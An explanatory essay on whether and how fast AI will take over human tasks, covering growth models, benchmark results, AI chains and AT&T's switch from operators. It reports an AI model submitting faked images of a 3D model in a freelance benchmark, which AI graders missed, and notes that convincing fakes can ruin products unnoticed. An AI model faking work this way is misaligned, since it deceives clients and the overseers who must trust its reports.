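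If automating a task takes a very large but finite amount of computing, Restrepo's result is only delayed, as Bara acknowledges. Labour keeps its share only if the requirement is infinite or computing stops growing. Bara's numerical example has one cognitive task and one physical task, and the physical one needs ten million times as much computing. Computing grows by about 22% a year. Machines take over the cognitive task after 11.5 years, and labour's share falls from 100% to 50%. They take over the physical task after about 92 years, and the share falls to zero. If computing doubled every year instead, they would take over the physical task after about 27 years.

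In Restrepo's paper the cost varies from task to task, although Bara also describes the paper as assuming the same cost for every task. The 50% comes from a production function with σ equal to 1. With σ below 1 and a physical task that machines could never do, labour's share would approach 100%, as in Jones and Tonetti's first case.

Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) raise a more practical objection in *Discussion*, a response to Restrepo's paper. They doubt that computing will keep getting cheaper at its old rate. Annual gains in microprocessor performance fell from 52% in 1994–2003 to 4% in 2015–2018, although the specialised chips that run AI kept improving for longer. They cite an analysis of visual tasks which found that people would remain cheaper for decades even if the cost of automating halved every year. They also think that some work, such as professional sport, has value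 only because people do it.

However, Thompson and colleagues give another reason to doubt that people are necessary. They point out that AI doesn't have to do every task for growth to continue without people. It only has to do some set of tasks that lets output grow without limit, and people could keep all the others without holding back growth.

They are also less confident than Restrepo that workers would gain. Restrepo shows that total wages with AGI would be at least as high as before it, because workers could otherwise set up a zone without AGI and produce as they used to. The comparison is with an economy without any automation, so it doesn't show that workers would be better off than they are today. Restrepo also assumes that computing and human skill are the only scarce resources, but workers in the zone might have to compete with the rest of the economy for land and energy.

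### Machines that learn from the work

In Restrepo's model, knowledge of how to automate a task simply arrives. In *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026), it comes from data generated each time anyone does the task, such as call transcripts or recordings of operations, which firms use to train machines for that task. More data always helps, but with diminishing returns.

In this model, a σ below 1 guarantees that machines take over every task in the limit, so doing a task that nothing else can replace does not protect people permanently. If automation stopped at some point, machines would still improve at the tasks they already had, and because σ is below 1, the price of using a machine would collapse relative to wages. People would keep doing the remaining tasks and producing data about them, so machines would keep getting better at those too (in the paper's words, labour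 "trains its own replacement"). Machines would eventually be the cheaper choice for those tasks as well.

If tasks can replace one another very easily, machines may concentrate on the tasks with the most data, while people keep others for good and wages grow without limit. This requires that data from one task be of no use for another. If data from each task also helps with neighbouring tasks, and these links connect the whole economy, machines eventually take over every task, no matter how easily tasks can replace one another.

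With a fixed amount of capital, the share of tasks people do falls as a power law in time, so each tenfold reduction takes several times longer than the one before. A small group of human tasks can therefore survive for a very long time. By comparison, if people lost 2% of their remaining tasks every year, each tenfold reduction would take about 115 years.

When the researchers let firms in the model build up capital, growth explodes while wages stagnate. Because the number of workers is constant, labour's share of income must then tend to zero, although the paper's main results concern wages and tasks rather than that share. People could therefore keep doing some tasks for a very long time even as labour's share of income vanishes.

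### How far to trust the numbers

Jones and Tonetti base their choice of σ mainly on estimates of how easily capital as a whole replaces labour as a whole. They cite a survey in which these estimates average 0.3, and more recent studies with estimates between 0.4 and 0.7. Over time, firms can move tasks from people to machines, which makes capital and labour look more interchangeable than the tasks themselves are. They therefore treat these estimates as an upper limit on σ.

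The other evidence is that the share of income paid for the use of computers has fallen from about 4.3% to 3.0% since 2000, even though computing power has grown enormously. We would expect this if computing and other inputs are complements. It is better evidence that σ is below 1 than that σ is 0.3, and the exact value matters a great deal for growth. With σ at 0.5, doing half of labour's work with infinite productivity would add 50% to output, compared with 19% at 0.3.

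The slower run is also close to the threshold for explosive growth. That threshold is set by Φ (phi), which measures the feedback between new ideas and automation. If Φ is below 1, growth eventually settles at a steady rate, and if it is above 1, growth explodes. In the slower run Φ is 0.95, based on capital's long-run share of income being 36%. But with the paper's own parameters, including σ at 0.3, its formula for that share gives 41%, which would raise Φ to about 1.1. The 36% corresponds to a σ of 0.2, the value that Bayesian Investor quoted from the paper in July. Small changes in σ can therefore determine whether growth in the slower run ever explodes, though the difference would take decades to become noticeable.

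The dispute over σ has less to do with whether people will keep their tasks, because all three long-run outcomes are possible at any σ below 1. A low σ makes human tasks a tighter limit on output for as long as people do them, but it doesn't determine how long that will be. The blogger Bayesian Investor similarly argues that σ stops mattering once the weak links are no longer human labour, and expects limits on growth after 2030 to come mostly from things like energy.

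The measure of past automation is less reliable. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to list at least 100 essential tasks in each industry, then estimate how far firms had automated each one at different dates. Their printed instructions for the car industry refer to the fraction of farms that had automated a task, apparently left over from the agricultural version. In the January version of their paper, they called this method the key "weak link" in their results, and they plan to repeat it many times to see how much the answers vary.

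The results are very sensitive to ChatGPT's estimate of the rate of automation. If the true rate was half that estimate, the minimum gap between machines' and people's improvement in private business would fall from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1, and the data would no longer show that fast-improving machines drove most of past growth. The list also includes only tasks that existed in 1950, so the exercise leaves out new kinds of work that people might move into.

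Even a perfect record of past automation might be a poor guide to AI. Bayesian Investor notes that the paper's data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much effect from systems that can transfer what they learn from one task to another, and expects robots to match typical human workers around the end of this decade. Coey, commenting on the January version, objects that in the model, new ideas improve machines in a fixed pattern across tasks, although companies have a strong incentive to direct research at the bottlenecks. The model also does not separately represent AI that improves AI, and it assumes that discovery will work as it did before.

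Coey's first objection seems the most serious for anyone relying on a permanent human task, because the more a bottleneck costs, the more a firm would pay to remove it. Jones and Tonetti allow for a break with the past, since their faster run applies the computer industry's record to the whole economy. They treat the two runs as extremes and expect reality to be a mix of them. Even the faster run takes about four decades to remove the last weak links, but it speeds up every task according to the same historical pattern, so it doesn't address the objection about targeted research.

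Coey admits that such changes are far easier to suggest than to build into a model. One suggestion is to drop Jones and Tonetti's assumption that people and machines are perfect substitutes within each task, since people often work with AI on the same task. If bottleneck tasks need both people and machines, better machines would make the person's part more productive, and people might keep doing part of the work even as machines did more of it.

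## How fast AI takes over the tasks it does poorly

The economic models leave open whether people will keep some essential task forever. How long people keep a particular task is easier to study, because researchers now test AI systems on the same kinds of work every few months and record how much the systems complete. Progress in these tests is fast but very uneven. Even if AI were equally likely to take over each task, it could take over most of them long before the last one.

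### An example with 100 tasks

This calculation uses invented numbers and doesn't come from a published study. Suppose people do 100 tasks, and machines take two years on average to learn each one, independently of the others. The learning times are exponentially distributed, so the chance that machines learn a remaining task in the next month is the same no matter how much time has passed.

While j tasks remain, the average wait until machines take the next one is 2/j years. With all 100 remaining, that is about a week. With one remaining, it is two years. Adding up the waits gives the average time until the last task goes:

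2 × (1/100 + 1/99 + … + 1/2 + 1) ≈ 10.4 years.

| Tasks machines have taken over | Average time |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 week |
| 50 | 1.4 years |
| 90 | 4.5 years |
| 99 | 8.4 years |
| 100 | 10.4 years |

AI spends more than half of the total time taking over the last ten tasks. Someone who saw it take over 63 tasks in the first two years, and expected it to continue at the same speed, would predict that it would finish about 14 months later. On average, it would take more than eight more years. The end date is also hard to predict, since the 90% range for when AI takes over the last task runs from 7 to 15 years after the start.

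However, machines rarely learn tasks one at a time, because a better model usually improves at many together. If the 100 tasks form ten groups of ten, and machines learn a whole group at once, they still take over half the tasks in about 1.3 years. But they take over the last group after 5.9 years, instead of the 10.4 years needed to take over every task when they learn each one separately. If a single advance lets machines take over all 100 tasks, the average wait for the last task is two years.

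Differences in difficulty instead lengthen the wait for the last task. If one of the 100 independent tasks takes machines twenty years on average to master instead of two, machines can still do half the tasks after 1.4 years, but the average wait for the last one rises to about 22 years. Early progress is almost the same in all of these cases except the single-advance case.

Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, tested whether AI improves at many office tasks together. They took more than 6,000 tasks from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of occupations, and collected more than 60,000 evaluations of AI's work from experienced workers. They mostly found a "rising tide", in which performance improves continuously across a broad range of tasks. They found little sign of "crashing waves", in which AI suddenly masters a narrow set of tasks.

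That is a reason to expect a shorter wait than 10.4 years, at least for the kinds of task in the sample. But the study covered only text-based tasks that a language model could attempt, and people judged the results. It therefore can't show whether AI is improving in the same way at tasks that need hands, a physical presence or months of follow-up, and the last human task might be one of these.

### Uneven ability inside one workflow

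AI research is a useful case because its steps depend on one another and AI companies have begun to measure them separately. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) describes a process much like Kremer's O-ring production. Researchers have to design an improvement, write tests for it, build the infrastructure to try it at scale, catch bugs and unsafe behaviour during training, and add what works to the main model. OpenAI expects the steps that are hardest to automate to take up a growing share of its researchers' effort.

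OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) estimates how often the company's AI agents complete research tasks without human intervention. An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal through many actions, such as editing code and running programs. In October, agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%.

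Success also varied with the kind of work. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that from 1 August to 18 October, agents succeeded 79% of the time when they monitored training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time when they wrote serving code, which runs a finished model for its users.

If a project needed one monitoring task and one serving-code task, and the two succeeded independently, agents would complete both about 20% of the time. Raising their success rate on monitoring to 100% would increase that only to 25%, while raising their success rate on serving code to 79% would increase it to 62%.

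OpenAI warns that its researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents, so the rise since March doesn't measure ability alone. The figures overstate the improvement if researchers learned to avoid tasks that agents do badly, and understate it if researchers became more ambitious.

A person also chose and described each task. OpenAI's September report, which covers January to July, found that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention. An AI classifier judged which tasks had succeeded, and OpenAI left out those whose outcome was uncertain. This probably excluded some of the work that requires the most judgement, because its results are often slow or hard to confirm.

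Some steps have moved to AI quickly. Several teams at OpenAI used to hold office hours to help colleagues fix failing experiments. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding them. But high-level planning was still a minimal part of what agents produced.

Anthropic instead measures the share of its AI research and development that its model Claude leads. Claude leads a task when it does most of the work from a broad instruction, under human supervision. That share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Claude itself provided some of the ratings used to calculate the share.

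### Choosing experiments and judging results

People who expect human work to last often point to judgement. Jones, for example, observes that people still decide which matrix a computer should invert. In research, judgement includes choosing a problem, deciding which experiments to run and working out what their results mean. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested the last two skills on eight AI research problems, including choosing training data and predicting human preferences.

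To separate judgement from programming skill, the researchers had each model describe experiments in words, and the same coding agent carried them out for everyone. Each attempt had up to 40 hours of computing on one high-end chip. They recruited 24 human experts, with at least two on each problem, and compared the models with the best human attempt. A model did well if it reached a given score with less computing than the expert needed.

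Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best experts, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. An average attempt cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert. The leading models' efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. The quality of their final results doubled only every 14.6 months throughout the period, so their best answers improved more slowly than the speed at which they reached good ones.

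This is strong evidence that choosing experiments is not a lasting human task when the goal is clear and feedback is quick. Jaffe and Sherburn chose the problems themselves and gave each one a reliable scoring method. When they withheld that method on four of the problems, an earlier model, Opus 5.0, went from 1.12 times as efficient as the experts to 0.54 times. The drop could be due to chance because there were only four problems, and the experts in the comparison had been able to see their scores.

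None of the 540 AI solutions that the researchers classified contained an idea that was new to the literature, and none of the experts' solutions did either. The experts had a clearer advantage in judging whether a result was meaningful. The strongest experts first measured how much scores varied when they repeated the same experiment, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Another Anthropic model, Fable 5.1, rarely repeated an experiment to check. This matters for oversight because an overseer has to know when an apparent improvement is just noise.

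Other tests show a similar weakness. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models which of two AI safety research proposals was better and compared their answers with the preferences of experienced researchers. Fable 5 agreed with the researchers on 60% of the 92 pairs, where guessing would give 50%. The human standard is also far from perfect, since the researchers' estimated agreement with each other was 77%, even after they discussed their disagreements and the test dropped judgements they didn't feel strongly about.

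METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, asked models to design new evaluations, but its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Researchers at OpenAI disagree about how long they will remain better than AI at coming up with ideas. In interviews for the November report, they said that the ideas they discussed behind the model GPT-6 Astra came from people, but that OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, had helped generate key insights for the later GPT-6.2 Astra. The Rundown AI quotes one researcher as having "no confidence" that people would keep this advantage.

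### Whole freelance projects

Delivering everything a client ordered is harder than completing a single task. The Remote Labor Index, created by the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, uses 240 real freelance projects to test whether AI can do it. The projects cover 23 fields, including architecture, animation and data analysis, and represent more than 6,000 hours of professional work, according to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*. Human evaluators compare the AI's work with a paid professional's, and the AI succeeds if its work is at least as good, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*.

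In October 2025, the best system succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. By July 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 16.1%, and the next best models 8.3% and 6.3%. 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese account of the July results, adds that US export controls interrupted the test after Fable 5 had tried 218 of the 240 projects. Even if it had failed the other 22, its rate would have been 14.6%. Fable 5 also had a budget of up to $150 per project, while the other models had $50.

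People supplied the instructions and files at the start and judged the work at the end. In between, the agents worked alone for up to 24 hours, with access to more than 30 professional programs. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* describes how a second agent acted as a demanding client and sent work back for revision. According to the Center for AI Safety, this loop allowed extra spending to improve the work.

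The Center also tried replacing the human evaluators with AI, but the AI evaluators overstated GPT-5.5's success rate almost threefold and Claude Opus 4.8's about two and a half times. In one project, GPT-5.5 submitted faked images of a 3D model, which an evaluator could discover only by opening the 3D model and inspecting its shape. Judging the work properly required the professional software that agents were poor at using.

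The last column gives the average time a task would stay with people if the share of work that AI fails kept shrinking by the same proportion each month. For comparison, that average was two years in the 100-task example.

| Work | Share AI failed at first | Share AI failed later | Months between | Implied average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI research tasks, 2–4 hours | 77% | 54% | 7 | 1.6 years |
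| OpenAI research tasks, 4–8 hours | 87% | 65% | 7 | 2.0 years |
| Whole freelance projects | 97.5% | 83.9% | about 8 | 4.4 years |

The pace for OpenAI's longer tasks happens to match the two years in the example. Even at the pace of its shorter tasks, the last of 100 independent tasks would take about 8.5 years. These figures are rough because they treat a success rate on a changing mix of work as if it measured progress through a fixed list of tasks that machines complete one by one. The freelance figure is especially uncertain because success on whole projects can rise slowly at first and then quickly, for a reason covered in the discussion of reliability.

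### Physical work and human senses

Jones and Tonetti expect people to keep some physical tasks for decades, such as rewiring a renovated building. Driving now looks much less secure. The Irish Times' *The gig economy faces its AI apocalypse* (2026) quotes a warning from Uber, the ride-hailing company, that robotaxis could mean "less work for many drivers over the long run". This is a forecast rather than a measured success rate. Even success at driving would tell us little about robots doing other physical work, because a robotaxi repeats one kind of task on similar streets, while an electrician in an old building may find something different behind every wall.

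Tasting food is another physical task, but the best model in *TasteBench* (2026) predicted people's food preferences about as well as a typical taster, despite having no experience of flavour. The model had to pick which of two foods a panel of ordinary consumers preferred on average. It was right 66.1% of the time, while the typical panellist's own ranking matched the rest of the panel on 65% of the same comparisons. Across all comparisons within a food category, the model was about as accurate as a panel of two people. The practical limit is around 82.5%, because the panels are inconsistent.

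The model predicts people's opinions without tasting anything, so those opinions are still the standard for judging it. Product developers use such predictions to decide which foods to send to human tasters. IFT's *Can AI Predict Deliciousness* describes a yogurt project in which an AI agent chose seven ingredients and an algorithm proposed three recipes. The developers made the recipes, collected ratings from a human panel and fed the ratings back to the algorithm. People still do the tasting with this method, but they have fewer recipes to taste.

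### Which tasks have lasted

Some predictions about durable work already look wrong. *Automation is coming for the gig economy* (The Straits Times, 2026) describes how both supporters and critics of the gig economy often portrayed it as the future of work. But in 2026, serious trouble hit Fiverr and Upwork, platforms where companies hire freelancers for well-defined projects such as copywriting and graphic design. AI still fails most of the projects in the Remote Labor Index, which come from Upwork. This suggests that a platform can lose business well before AI can do the typical project on it.

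AI has taken over tasks fastest where a computer can check success. Developers can train a model on such tasks through reinforcement learning, which rewards it for successful attempts. In a December test, Claude Opus 5.5 improved scientific programs more than experts had on 86 of 100 tasks. EconoTimes' *Claude Opus 5.5 Outperformed Expert Solutions* (2026) notes that the agents started from working programs and had up to 12 hours for each, before hidden tests scored the result. People had therefore already decided what each program was for and how to measure improvement.

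People have kept more of the work that has no such score or where the score takes a long time to arrive, such as choosing a research direction, designing a useful evaluation, judging a proposal and deciding whether an apparent improvement is real. These tasks are closer to oversight than most of the work AI has taken over, which gives some reason to hope that people's remaining tasks could give them some control. But people's advantage is measured against current models. TasteVal shows how fast it can shrink once someone finds a way to score part of the judgement, and every attempt to measure the rest, including TASTE, brings developers closer to a score they could train on.

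Other tasks last because people set the standard, such as judging how food tastes. Better AI can reduce how often people are needed for these tasks, but it cannot remove the need entirely. However, a taster learns little about the AI system, like the annotator who labels pictures.

### Average success and reliability

A firm that depends on every step going right needs much more than a machine that usually succeeds. METR's best-known measure of progress on long software tasks, the 50% time horizon, shows how large the difference can be. Fithian (2026) explains in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that this horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. A model with a five-hour horizon therefore fails half the tasks that would take a person five hours.

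This horizon has grown faster than close observers expected. In January 2026, when the best model had a horizon of about five hours, Ajeya Cotra forecast about 24 hours by the end of the year. Claude Opus 4.6, released soon afterwards, reached about 12 hours, and by March Cotra considered the forecast much too cautious (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). The 12-hour estimate is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, because the test contained few very long tasks. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), added much longer and more open-ended tasks and found that some abilities were still improving exponentially.

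Requiring more reliability shortens the horizon considerably. In 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success but only 25 minutes at 80%, according to METR figures quoted in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025). If we draw a standard logistic curve through those two points, with task length on a logarithmic scale, the horizon at 99% success is about half a minute. That is roughly 280 times shorter than the 50% horizon, a gap of about eight doublings.

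ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, estimated that horizons were doubling about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 210 days historically. If the curve kept its shape, a model would take about three years at the faster pace, or nearly five at the slower one, to go from completing a task half the time to completing it 99% of the time. This is only a rough guide. Fithian finds that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, so the simple curve fits badly in that range, and nobody should rely on it for very short tasks.

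Suppose a freelance project has ten equally difficult steps that must all go right, and that success at one step doesn't affect the others. If AI succeeds at 2.5% of such projects, it gets each step right 69% of the time. If it succeeds at 16.1%, it gets each step right 83% of the time. An agent with that 83% rate would look capable in most tests of single steps, but it would fail about five projects out of six.

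However, further small improvements would have a large effect. At 95% per step, AI would complete 60% of the projects, and at 99% it would complete 90%. A low success rate on whole projects is therefore weak evidence that people will keep the work for long. The rate may be low because AI can't do one essential step at all, in which case people could keep that step for years. It may also be low because AI falls slightly short on every step, and then AI could take over the whole project suddenly.

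The averages also combine failures with different consequences. If an agent stops and asks for help, a person can finish the task, but if it submits a convincing fake, it can ruin the product without anyone noticing. In O-ring production, two systems with the same success rate may therefore differ greatly in value, depending on how often their failures are visible.

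## How firms reorganise work to remove the human step

A firm can stop using people for a task before AI does it well, either by reorganising work to avoid the task or by changing the product so that nobody needs to do it. The firm gains more from doing this as the other tasks speed up.

Suppose a pharmacist takes six minutes to check a prescription, and so checks 80 in an eight-hour day, while the rest of the pharmacy could fill 100. If each prescription earns $5, removing the check would bring in another $100 a day. Now suppose machines for counting and labelling raise the rest of the pharmacy's capacity to 400. The pharmacist still checks 80, but removing the check would now bring in another $1,600 a day, if there are enough customers. The owner could hire four more pharmacists instead, but removing the check would then save five salaries.

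If the law allowed it, the pharmacy's owner could buy software that checks doses. The pharmacy could also let repeat prescriptions through unchecked, or stop selling medicines that often interact with others. The software would have to be good at the pharmacist's work, but the other two changes require no AI. This is an everyday version of Coey's objection that companies aim their research at bottlenecks.

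### Running AI steps together

A firm can also let AI continue through a step that people do better. In *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) model a firm whose work is a fixed sequence of essential steps ("step" is their word for what other economists call a task). A worker can do a step by hand or have AI do it and check the result. When AI does several steps in a row, it can pass its work from one to the next, and the worker checks only the final output. Demirer and colleagues call this an AI chain.

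Their example is a data scientist who defines a business question, finds the data, analyses it, drafts a report and presents the findings. AI could do the middle three steps as one chain. The data scientist would then read the draft report without separately checking the data or the analysis, which would run "entirely beneath their awareness".

The firm in the model wants to use as little of the worker's time as possible. Doing a step by hand takes time tᴹ. Instructing AI and checking one attempt takes tᴬ, and the attempt succeeds with probability q. The worker repeats this until an attempt succeeds, so the expected time is tᴬ/q. In a chain every step has to succeed, but the worker spends time only on the last one:

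expected time for a chain = (tᴬ of the last step) ÷ (the q's of all its steps multiplied together).

Demirer and colleagues illustrate this with three steps.

| Step | By hand (tᴹ) | One AI attempt, with check (tᴬ) | AI's success rate (q) | Expected time with AI (tᴬ/q) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 25 | 25 | 95% | 26.3 |
| Second | 6 | 3.5 | 30% | 11.7 |
| Third | 8 | 4 | 90% | 4.4 |

If the firm considers each step separately, the worker does the first two and AI does the third, for a total of 25 + 6 + 4.4 = 35.4. If AI does all three as a chain, the expected time is

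4 ÷ (0.95 × 0.3 × 0.9) = 15.6.

The firm gives the second step to AI, even though the worker could do it by hand in about half the time it takes to get it done with AI. AI does the first step reliably, but checking the result takes as long as doing the step by hand, so AI saves nothing there if somebody has to check. When AI does the steps as a chain, the first step needs no check of its own, and this accounts for most of the saving. But the chain has to continue to a step that is quick to check, so AI does the second step too.

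The same figures show how much the neighbouring steps matter. If the second step stood alone, the firm would hand it to AI only once AI succeeded at it 58% of the time. If only the third step came after it, 43% would be enough. With both neighbours in place, the threshold is about 12%. AI's success rate on a single task is therefore a poor guide to when people will stop doing that task.

Demirer and colleagues prove a more general result for a step and its immediate neighbours, holding the rest of the process fixed. However large a person's advantage at a step, there are neighbouring steps that would lead the firm to give it to AI. Improvements in AI never lead the firm to give a step back to a person. Every step in the model is essential, so the output depends on the second step as much as before, but this doesn't protect the person who used to do that step.

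### What the worker still checks

Giving AI all three steps also reduces the checked share, the fraction of AI outputs that a person or machine checks before use, from 100% to a third.

The model assumes that the worker can always tell from the last output whether the whole chain succeeded. Suppose the worker instead misses one failure in ten. If AI does only the third step, and the worker makes no mistakes on the other two, about 1% of accepted products are faulty. If AI does all three, about 22% are faulty, because the worker has to reject many more bad attempts. Missing failures also lowers the expected time from 15.6 to 12.1, since the worker accepts a product sooner, so a manager who measured only time would think the process had improved.

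Over a longer period, the firm can also redesign jobs. Demirer and colleagues assume that pay rises with the skill a job requires, and a chain requires only the skill to check its last output. The firm may therefore replace an expert with a lower-paid worker who couldn't do the earlier steps. Demirer and colleagues don't predict whether jobs will become broader or narrower, because AI can make it cheaper both to combine tasks in one job and to pass work between people.

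The order of the steps can keep people in a process for a while. Another of the paper's examples has two steps that AI does fairly well and two that it does badly. If they alternate, the firm uses no AI and the work takes 28 units of time. If the two steps AI does fairly well are adjacent, AI does both as a chain, and the total falls to about 24. In the February version of the paper, Demirer and colleagues compared lecturing with tutoring. A lecturer can hand research, slides and examples to AI together, while a tutor does similar work between exchanges with a student. The researchers expect this obstacle to disappear if AI becomes good enough to do all of the tutoring. A college could remove it sooner by replacing tutorials with lectures, if students would accept this.

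Some evidence suggests that companies and workers use AI in this way. Demirer and colleagues combined the O*NET catalogue of tasks with records of what people use Claude for, and had a language model put each occupation's tasks in order. Tasks done with AI occurred in longer runs than they would by chance. Among similar tasks in different occupations, a task was 4 to 6 percentage points more likely to involve AI if the one immediately before or after it did. The runs were still short, averaging 1.45 tasks, so more than half were single tasks.

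They also tested whether AI is used less when the tasks it can do are scattered. They found that it was in a catalogue of business processes for which practitioners had recorded the order of the steps, but they found no clear effect in the O*NET data. These associations do not prove cause. The tests also group AI work that a person checked with AI work that nobody checked, so they show that uses of AI cluster together, but not that people have stopped checking the steps in the middle.

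### Telephone operators

Early telephone calls went through an operator, who asked whom the caller wanted and joined the two lines by plugging a wire into a switchboard. In 1889 Almon Strowger, an undertaker in Kansas City, invented a machine to make the connection instead. *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2023) repeats an allegation that he did so because the local operator was married to a competitor and was redirecting his calls.

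If the story is true, Strowger wanted a machine because the operator had discretion and misused it. Human oversight depends on the same discretion, since an operator who can misdirect a call can also refuse to connect a fraudulent one. People who are harmed by a worker's choices, or dislike them, have a reason to prefer a machine that makes none. But the story concerns only one inventor's motive. AT&T, which provided most American telephone service, had other reasons for automating and did not finish until 1978.

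AT&T's main difficulty was the growth of its telephone network. A network with Q subscribers has Q(Q−1)/2 possible connections, so 45,000 subscribers have more than a billion. Ten times as many subscribers means about a hundred times as many possible connections, and AT&T needed more and better operators to handle them. By 1920 operators made up 65% of telephone workers. An AT&T memorandum of 1930 warned that if growth continued, the company would within a few years need most of the young women available for recruitment. Like the pharmacy owner, AT&T had a strong reason to remove the step that held up all the others.

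AT&T's early tests of automatic equipment, in the 1900s, found no worthwhile savings and no better service. The company began recommending the machines for large cities in 1917 and installed its first dial telephones in 1919, in Norfolk, Virginia. About a third of its telephones had dial service by 1930, and 60% by 1940.

AT&T needed more than better machines to replace its operators, because they did more than connect calls. They also timed calls, wrote billing tickets, looked up numbers and helped in emergencies. Feigenbaum and Gross describe switching as an "integral task", meaning that many of a firm's other activities depend on it. To automate it, AT&T had to replace telephones and directories, rewire exchanges and sometimes construct new buildings. It also had to change its accounts and persuade regulators to approve new prices. Callers used to ask for an exchange by name, so AT&T put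 letters as well as numbers on the dial. It had to teach customers to dial, and some resented doing work that operators used to do.

Feigenbaum and Gross's model shows why a firm might refuse to automate such a task by itself. Suppose an activity such as billing costs 1 unit before any savings. Automating the switchboard saves 0.15, automating the billing saves another 0.15, and doing both in the same way, whether by hand or by machine, saves 0.20 because they fit together. (These numbers are invented.)

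| Switchboard | Billing | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| By hand | By hand | 0.80 |
| Machine | By hand | 0.85 |
| By hand | Machine | 0.85 |
| Machine | Machine | 0.50 |

When billing is done by hand, replacing the operator raises the cost from 0.80 to 0.85, even before the firm pays for the machine. Once billing is automated, the cost is 0.85 with the operator and 0.50 without. The connections between tasks that protect the operator at first therefore make keeping one more expensive later. This is consistent with AI chains, where a step is more likely to be automated when the steps next to it are. A human step may survive for decades because the work around it was designed for people, then disappear soon after that work changes.

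Even after AT&T knew how to mechanise local switching, doing so was much more profitable in large cities, which had far more possible connections to manage and more calls over which to spread the cost of a machine. By 1940 it had at least partly mechanised 98% of the 50 largest cities in Feigenbaum and Gross's sample, but only 7% of those outside the top 500. Operators therefore kept doing local switching longest in small places, where the network depended on them least. The last manual exchange served Santa Catalina Island in California, which had about 2,000 people.

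When a small or medium-sized city switched to dial telephone service, the number of operators fell by nearly half. The remaining operators were older on average and handled calls such as long-distance, information and emergency calls. The small number of managers and service inspectors grew slightly. Automation can therefore create some supervisory jobs, but far fewer than it removes, and they may not go to the people who did the original work.

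AT&T was a regulated monopoly, which may make it unusual, but Britain took from 1912 to 1976 to automate its exchanges and Australia from 1912 to 1991, under different rules and with state-run telephone services. Feigenbaum and Gross also argue that regulation encouraged AT&T to buy equipment, since it could use the expense to justify higher prices.

### What companies report now

Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) draws on 66 interviews with people at 58 companies that use Claude. In these interviews, the most valuable uses of AI often involved reorganising roles and workplaces around it. The sample is limited because Anthropic interviewed its own customers. Faisal adds in *AI Isn't Firing People Yet* (2026) that the researchers chose American companies for variety and didn't try to represent the whole economy.

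One approach, quoted in Cawley's *The underlying approach was to shift people's jobs* (2026), was to "shift people's jobs toward the tasks that AI can't yet accomplish". Economists expect jobs made of residual tasks to arise this way. But AI may later be able to do those tasks too, so the company may have to redesign the job again, and at some point it may decide that the job isn't worth redesigning.

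Companies can remove human steps without dismissing anyone. Neely (2026), in *AI's job impact is showing up in the hiring plan*, reports that two-thirds of the companies studied said they were hiring less because of AI, while only two described someone losing a job because the company had eliminated the position. One company cut the number of reviewers it planned to hire by more than 90% after an AI agent began checking documents against the company's approval rules. This is a warning for people who expect to keep their jobs by reviewing AI's work, because review becomes a bottleneck as soon as AI produces work faster than people can read it.

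*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026, the company's AI agents were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. *An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) attributes 80% of the delays in Claude sessions at Anthropic to agents waiting for people. If that means 80% of the time lost, halving the wait for people would cut the total delay by 40%, while halving all the other delays would cut it by 10%. Employees have responded by building tools to follow what their agents are doing. These tools may help people oversee more work, but the company could also shorten the wait by having agents ask for approval less often.

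Software companies face the same pressure in code review, where a programmer reads a colleague's change before it goes into use. Wilmers and colleagues found that Anthropic was producing more code per person, which leaves each person with more to review. An agent that reviews code would relieve this bottleneck, just as the other company's agent did for documents. But the document agent worked from the company's existing approval rules, while a code reviewer often has to decide whether a change is a good idea. The document case makes it plausible that AI will replace much human code review, but it isn't evidence that companies have already done so.

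The interviews also revealed obstacles much like AT&T's. Huxiu's *A社曝光了一份AI整顿职场魔幻实录，请甩给你那位沉迷AI提效的老板* (2026) describes employees with no programming background who used AI to write software for their own work, which left it unclear who would maintain the software. The operations director of a large law firm dropped a plan to build a recruitment dashboard this way after working out the cost. Other employees sent colleagues long AI-written messages that took seconds to produce and more than ten minutes to understand. At one company, the chief investment officer discovered that an AI-generated financial forecast used outdated assumptions. A check of the finished forecast can easily miss an error like that because it enters at an early step.

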